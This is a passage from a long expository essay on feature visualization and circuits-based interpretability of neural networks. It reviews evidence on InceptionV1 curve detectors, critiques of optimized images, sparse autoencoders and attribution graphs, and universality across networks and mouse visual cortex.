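Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Choosing the copy that left the main object most visible would have scored about 63%. Two authors also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

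So the optimized pictures carried some causal information, but no more than photographs did, although this was supposed to be the pictures' special advantage. Adding the pictures to photographs brought no measurable improvement in this task. That result fits poorly with "Zoom In", which called the combination of optimized pictures and dataset examples "quite a strong argument" on its own.

The test is crude because it uses a square of fixed size. Results also varied a lot between neurons; people did well, for example, on one that apparently responds to yellow and black. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from only two of the branches in each block, and the curve detectors are in another, so the experiment is evidence about the method in general and not about the curve detectors.

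### What the extremes leave out

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that the optimized pictures showed whatever the researchers chose, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. This proves that the pictures can fail to reflect a network's ordinary behaviour. An auditor who relied on pictures of a network supplied by someone else could be deceived, but InceptionV1 had no such alterations.

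They therefore also examined the unaltered network. For each class, they optimized an image for its output neuron and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, an optimized cat image and a cat photograph produced activations about as different as a pizza photograph and a cat photograph did. The score rose only in the last third.

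Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence is strong for output neurons, but it does not carry over directly to the curve detectors. These are only a few layers from the pixels, so there are far fewer steps in which the network could process a visualization and a photograph along different paths.

Their third argument is mathematical. At best, feature visualization finds the inputs where a function f is largest and smallest. Take two functions of a number x between 0 and 1, both with their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays close to 0 until just before the end, and the second jumps close to 1 right after the start. Their extremes are identical, yet at x = 0.5 one is about 0 and the other about 1. The safest guess is halfway between the extremes, which can be wrong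 by as much as

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks and many simpler kinds of function, no method of inferring a function's behavior from its extremes can guarantee a better result. The exceptions include constant functions and straight lines in one dimension.

The proof limits what someone who knows only a neuron's extremes can guarantee. It does not show that trained neurons usually behave as erratically as the example, and a researcher with photographs and weights knows much more. But the middle of the range seems to matter in practice. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different. This makes it more likely that the 45% left over for 3b:379 matters.

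### How much depended on the pictures?

The Circuits thread did not rely on pictures alone to show that neurons detect curves. The drawings, the rotated photographs and the hand-built network would still support the claim without the first of the seven arguments, which was feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues advise using the pictures to explore, not to confirm, and always together with other methods, which is close to what the team did here.

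The evidence is weaker for other neurons. The team spent months on the curve family, after expecting the work to take a week. *Curve Detectors* still says that a picture and a set of dataset examples, which take seconds to look up, are together strong evidence of what a neuron does. The names that the team gave to neurons after a few minutes' study are reasonable hypotheses, and the later experiments give no reason to reject them, but they haven't passed the tests that the curve detectors passed.

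### Newer pictures and newer tests

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to make the pictures more like photographs. They collected real images that excite a neuron, then optimized a new image to produce a similar distribution of activations in earlier layers, rather than to maximize the neuron's activation. They gave more weight to the activations that matter for the neuron. To check the results, they used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify the class each picture was meant to show. CLIP was right for 67% of pictures made from a ResNet-50, a more recent classifier than InceptionV1, compared with 7% for the 2017 method and 69% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a user study also found the new pictures easier to interpret than those from competing methods.

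A method that imitates photographs can include features that merely accompany whatever activates the neuron, so it relies on relevance weighting to exclude them. Görgün and colleagues object to methods that use an image generator because it is hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the generator.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that risk and use a generator anyway. They argue that the most extreme image is a poor representative even of strongly activating ones. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the point: the likeliest single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. They propose drawing typical images from

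q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how probable the image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation it causes, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and raising β favours images that excite the feature more. They applied it to 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, which they had extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people who did not know which method had produced which images rated how clearly each set showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new images averaged 2.92, and those from a 2023 refinement of the older optimization method averaged 1.92. The raters did not score real photographs, so the study doesn't show whether the new pictures would beat the baseline that won in 2020. Zhou and colleagues also note that preferring natural images could hide things that excite the model but don't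 look natural.

Others have applied the method to new subjects. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimizes images for features inside image generators. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produce images meant to raise or lower activity in regions of the human visual cortex and in artificial neurons, without optimizing each image separately.

The larger change is in how researchers check an interpretation. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the team's experiment with drawn curves into an automatic procedure. The procedure groups the photographs that excite a neuron, proposes a concept in words for each group, has an image generator produce new pictures of that concept, and measures how often these activate the neuron. For one neuron, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the photographs, but pictures of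 the first activated it 26% of the time and pictures of the second 98%. Across a late layer of ResNet-50, the procedure's concepts activated the right neuron 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. A generator asked for a curly coat will probably also draw a dog, so the test can still leave unclear which of the two the neuron detects.

Studies with human participants have also become much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of a large crowdsourced comparison from $108,000 to $720. Oikarinen and Weng's method was the best of five for explaining neurons, by a sizeable margin. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of naming whatever activates it most.

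Some current work doesn't use optimized pictures. To decide whether a neuron responds to one thing or several, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a vision-language model the 20 photographs that activate the neuron most, each with a map of where in the image it fires. The maps help with the problem of the clocks, because they can show that the neuron fires along the rim and not at the hands. But the top 20 photographs leave out the weak activations, which were the hardest part of the case that 3b:379 detects curves.

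## Which early claims depended on these methods, and how have they fared?

"Zoom In" made three general claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer, often a single neuron, and researchers can rigorously study and understand it.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
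3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

Olah and colleagues described their claims as "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, while the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

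### Features

The first claim depended most on feature visualization. The pictures of InceptionV1's neurons appeared to show detectors for curves, fur, wheels and dogs' heads. Skeptics suspected that classifiers rely mainly on texture. They also argued that unreadable neurons might matter more than readable ones, or that researchers had misread the pictures. Pictures alone can't settle this. A dog-head detector would produce an image full of fur, eyes and snouts, but so would a detector of textures that usually accompany dogs' heads.

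The team's best answer to the view that neurons detect only texture came from the weights. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Detecting a jumble of dog textures wouldn't require this arrangement. The circuit is good evidence that some neurons detect more than texture, though it doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy depends on them.

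InceptionV1 was also a favourable place to test the claim. So many of its individual neurons made sense that the researchers could often study those, each of which the software could visualize, instead of choosing among infinitely many directions. Neurons in large language models are harder to use this way. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that these neurons respond to many concepts and are so often non-zero that it is hard to tell when one is really firing.

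Even InceptionV1 had polysemantic neurons, such as 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

### A car spread over dogs

One circuit suggested where such neurons come from. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. To the team's surprise, the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, in particular dogs, instead of continuing with another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

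A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how a network can do this without losing information. Neuron A fires for dogs with floppy ears and neuron B for dogs with pointed ears, while a car excites both:

| In the image | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 1 | 0 |
| Pointy-eared dog | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |

Three neurons in a later layer can separate them again:

floppy = max(0, A − B)

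pointed = max(0, B − A)

car = max(0, A + B − 1)

Each detector in the later layer outputs 1 for its own object and 0 for the other two, so two neurons, A and B, carry three features. The scheme fails if both kinds of dog appear in the same patch, because A and B are then both 1 and the later layer wrongly detects a car.

The team proposed that InceptionV1 can mix dogs and cars with little harm because they rarely appear together, and that mixing them frees neurons for more important work. A layer has plenty of room for such mixing because, although n neurons allow only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

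The circuit shows that the network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so an inability to tell them apart doesn't explain why it later mixed them. The explanation that mixing them saves neurons was a conjecture in 2020, based on few examples. Feature visualization had helped to identify the neurons on both sides of the connection.

### Looking for the directions

If a network spreads its features over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt. They approximate a layer's activations x as a sum:

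x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, each f(x) measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active at once. There are usually several times as many directions as neurons.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the first five layers of InceptionV1. Gorton tested the new features on drawn curves, as the circuits team had done, and found curve detectors that filled several of the gaps between the ten known ones. Researchers could not have found these detectors by examining one neuron at a time.

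The autoencoder also split neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. It produced one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. The third feature shrank and the other two grew, which supports the suspicion.

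Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and presented examples without measuring how typical they were. The labels still came from feature visualization and dataset examples, but the examples now covered ten levels of activation, a sensible precaution because the strongest ones alone can be misleading. The main experiment assumed that each feature stays within one of a layer's parallel branches, but a later experiment in the same paper showed that even the most concentrated feature in mixed3b had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch Gorton had studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) later reported features spread across layers as well.

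*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) tested whether features identified with the help of optimized images affect a network's decisions. Flovik trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the output of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and optimized images to help identify the features it found. One image started as noise and developed the texture of a golf ball. Flovik also edited the classifier's weights to suppress a "church" feature, and the classifier's accuracy on churches fell to almost zero with little effect on other classes. This is causal evidence, but from an easy case, because the features are one step from the output and the main test used a small set of distinct classes.

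A broader evaluation, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It covered 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. Every autoencoder reconstructed the activations well, accounting for at least 89% of their variance. To test whether the features made sense, the researchers gave a language model captions of image patches and the feature's activation on each. The language model named the concept, then used that name to predict the feature's activations on other patches. On a scale where 0 means no relation between predicted and actual activations and 1 means a perfect match, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

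Captions lose visual detail, so the test itself may explain some of the poor results. But in a small survey on two features, people scored lower than the language model. Other measures of interpretability also did not agree with this one, and mostly did not agree with each other. The first claim allowed for features that are directions rather than neurons, and Gorton's curve detectors support this. But an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer accurately from directions that nobody understands, and some researchers now argue that concepts occupy curved surfaces rather than single directions.

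### Circuits

In circuits research, feature visualization mainly helped researchers name features. They worked out the rest from the weights, which in the curve circuit were clear enough for Olah to rebuild the algorithm by hand. Weights in language models have proved much harder to interpret.

Polysemantic neurons are one obstacle. Researchers often replace them with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. Each feature has one direction, e, that it reads from and another, d, that it writes to. The weight from feature i to a later feature j measures how far the two directions overlap:

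w(i→j) = d_i · e_j

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines the attribution of feature i as its activation times this weight. The circuits team had used the same formula for curve detectors, with neurons in place of features.

The other obstacle is interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model and extracted 4,096 features, which interact through a channel only 256 numbers wide. Because at most 256 directions can be mutually perpendicular in that channel, many pairs of unrelated features have a sizeable weight between them.

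For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the fragment "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the weights from largest to smallest would see this one first.

Writing out every connection in a one-layer model turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output barely hurt performance. But nearly half of a random sample of the weights helped the model on average, if only slightly, which leaves tens of millions to interpret. They suspect that choosing better features would help more than finding a better way to filter the weights.

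Weights can be used to describe some features in language models. Golimblevskaia and colleagues did this with only a quick check that the proposed words activated the features. Their method did as well as or better than methods based on text examples for features that respond to the same words everywhere, but it failed for features that depend on context.

### Back to single inputs

According to Turner and colleagues, researchers originally turned to individual prompts in order to avoid interference weights. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the resulting "attribution graphs" and applied them to an 18-layer language model. Hanna and colleagues, who built a public version of the software, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

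1. Run a prompt through the model and use transcoders to find the active features.
2. Hold the attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, and the other non-linear parts at their values for this prompt. Each feature's total before its own non-linear step is then an exact sum of contributions from the input, earlier features and error terms.
3. Compute the contributions and discard the small ones.
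4. Label and group the remaining features, then change some of them to see whether the output changes as expected.

This revives the layer-to-layer attribution of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with learned features instead of neurons. It hides much of the interference, because a weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing. But each graph describes only one prompt, so it lacks the generality that made weights attractive.

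Because attention is held fixed, the graphs don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of this. The transcoders' errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret, and sometimes much of the explanation depends on them. Still, the fourth step makes the graphs testable, and researchers have used circuits of features to study grammar, gender bias and other behaviour. The second claim has held up in that people find circuits and check them, but they still can't read a large model's algorithms directly from its weights.

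### Why text examples replaced pictures

The labels in these graphs usually come from passages of text that activate a feature, the text counterpart of dataset examples. Feature visualization depends on changing an image by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with text because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. Searching a dataset is also efficient, since one pass through a large body of text yields examples for thousands of features.

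Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) wrote in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that nobody had yet applied feature visualization successfully to language models. Their program swaps words and keeps a range of candidates, from fluent text that activates the target weakly to near-gibberish that activates it strongly. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) improved on this with *ADAPT*, which takes about 80 seconds per run on one graphics processor.

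Their reasons for trying are similar to those given in 2017. If a concept appears in the dataset mostly in French, dataset examples can't show whether a feature responds to the concept or to French, just as photographs couldn't separate the dumbbell from the arm. The argument applies as well to text as to images, but dataset examples take less compute and so far remain the more widely used method.

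### Universality

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for the third claim "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks, some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They also considered earlier studies that had found correlated neurons in different networks inconclusive, because two different features, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector, can fire on many of the same photographs. Better evidence would show the same feature built from the same parts in different networks.

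*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other. These are the texture-change neurons that Schubert had analysed. Biologists already knew of curve detectors in animals, but nobody had predicted these neurons, so their discovery eased the worry that the team could only find what it expected.

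The pictures optimized for these neurons all had fine detail on only one side, even when the program was set to make them differ. Photographs that activated the neurons often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The team then drew patterns with a different frequency on each side and rotated them. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

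Schubert's factorization had found two groups of inputs to these neurons, one for high frequencies and one for low, and these groups explained how the neurons work. The team visualized each group and tested it on artificial patterns of a single frequency. The groups responded as expected, mostly regardless of orientation. In a detector, the high-frequency group excites one side and inhibits the other, and the low-frequency group does the reverse. The next layer uses the detectors' output mainly to find the boundaries of objects.

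Similar neurons appeared in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 at 29% of the network's depth, and in InceptionV4 at 33%, the same as in InceptionV1. The team also factored the weights in AlexNet, a ResNet and InceptionV3, and found the same two groups. InceptionV1 passes these connections through a bottleneck, which could have produced the groups by itself, but they also appeared in networks without one, which helps rule out that explanation. For this family, both the feature and its circuit recur across networks. All of these networks are image classifiers of broadly the same kind, so the result gives little evidence about other tasks or more abstract features.

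Olah and colleagues had proposed a harder test of universality, which was to look in brains for features first found in artificial networks. They wrote that finding one would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) may have found a counterpart in mice, which they report in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. Their method was a form of feature visualization. They recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but that the network predicted would all excite it strongly. When they showed the images to the mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did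 to their single best image. The network had predicted 85%.

Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two, responding to a fixed pattern in one part and to any piece of a certain texture in the other. About 77% of the neurons examined responded best to finer detail in the flexible part than in the fixed part, and about 5% showed the reverse. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the artificial detectors.

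The resemblance is striking but partial. The 2021 description did not include the combination of a fixed part with a flexible one, and the study made the comparison afterwards rather than testing a prediction. The frequency preferences also come from the trained model of the mouse's neurons, not from direct recordings. The result is encouraging evidence for universality in early vision, but it falls short of the test the circuits team had in mind.

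### The microscope

Much of the evidence in "Zoom In" consisted of pictures and careful description, and critics found such work unscientific. "Zoom In" responded with the example of the discovery of cells, which was qualitative and changed biology. By its account, the microscope languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell.

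The example shows that qualitative research can matter, which few would deny, but not that these particular pictures matter. People also drew wrong conclusions from what they saw through microscopes, as Schwann did with his third claim.

Researchers at the time mostly wanted to judge interpretability by benchmarks or user studies, which measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that could turn out false. Claims about a whole network are hard to test, but researchers can test a claim about a small circuit by editing its weights and checking whether the effect matches their prediction. The hand-built curve detectors met this standard, and the interventions on attribution graphs are an attempt to meet it. Olah and colleagues also complained in their essay that the field had no shared way to evaluate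 its results. The measures that Chiaburu and colleagues compared in 2026 disagreed, which suggests that the field still has none for features in vision models.
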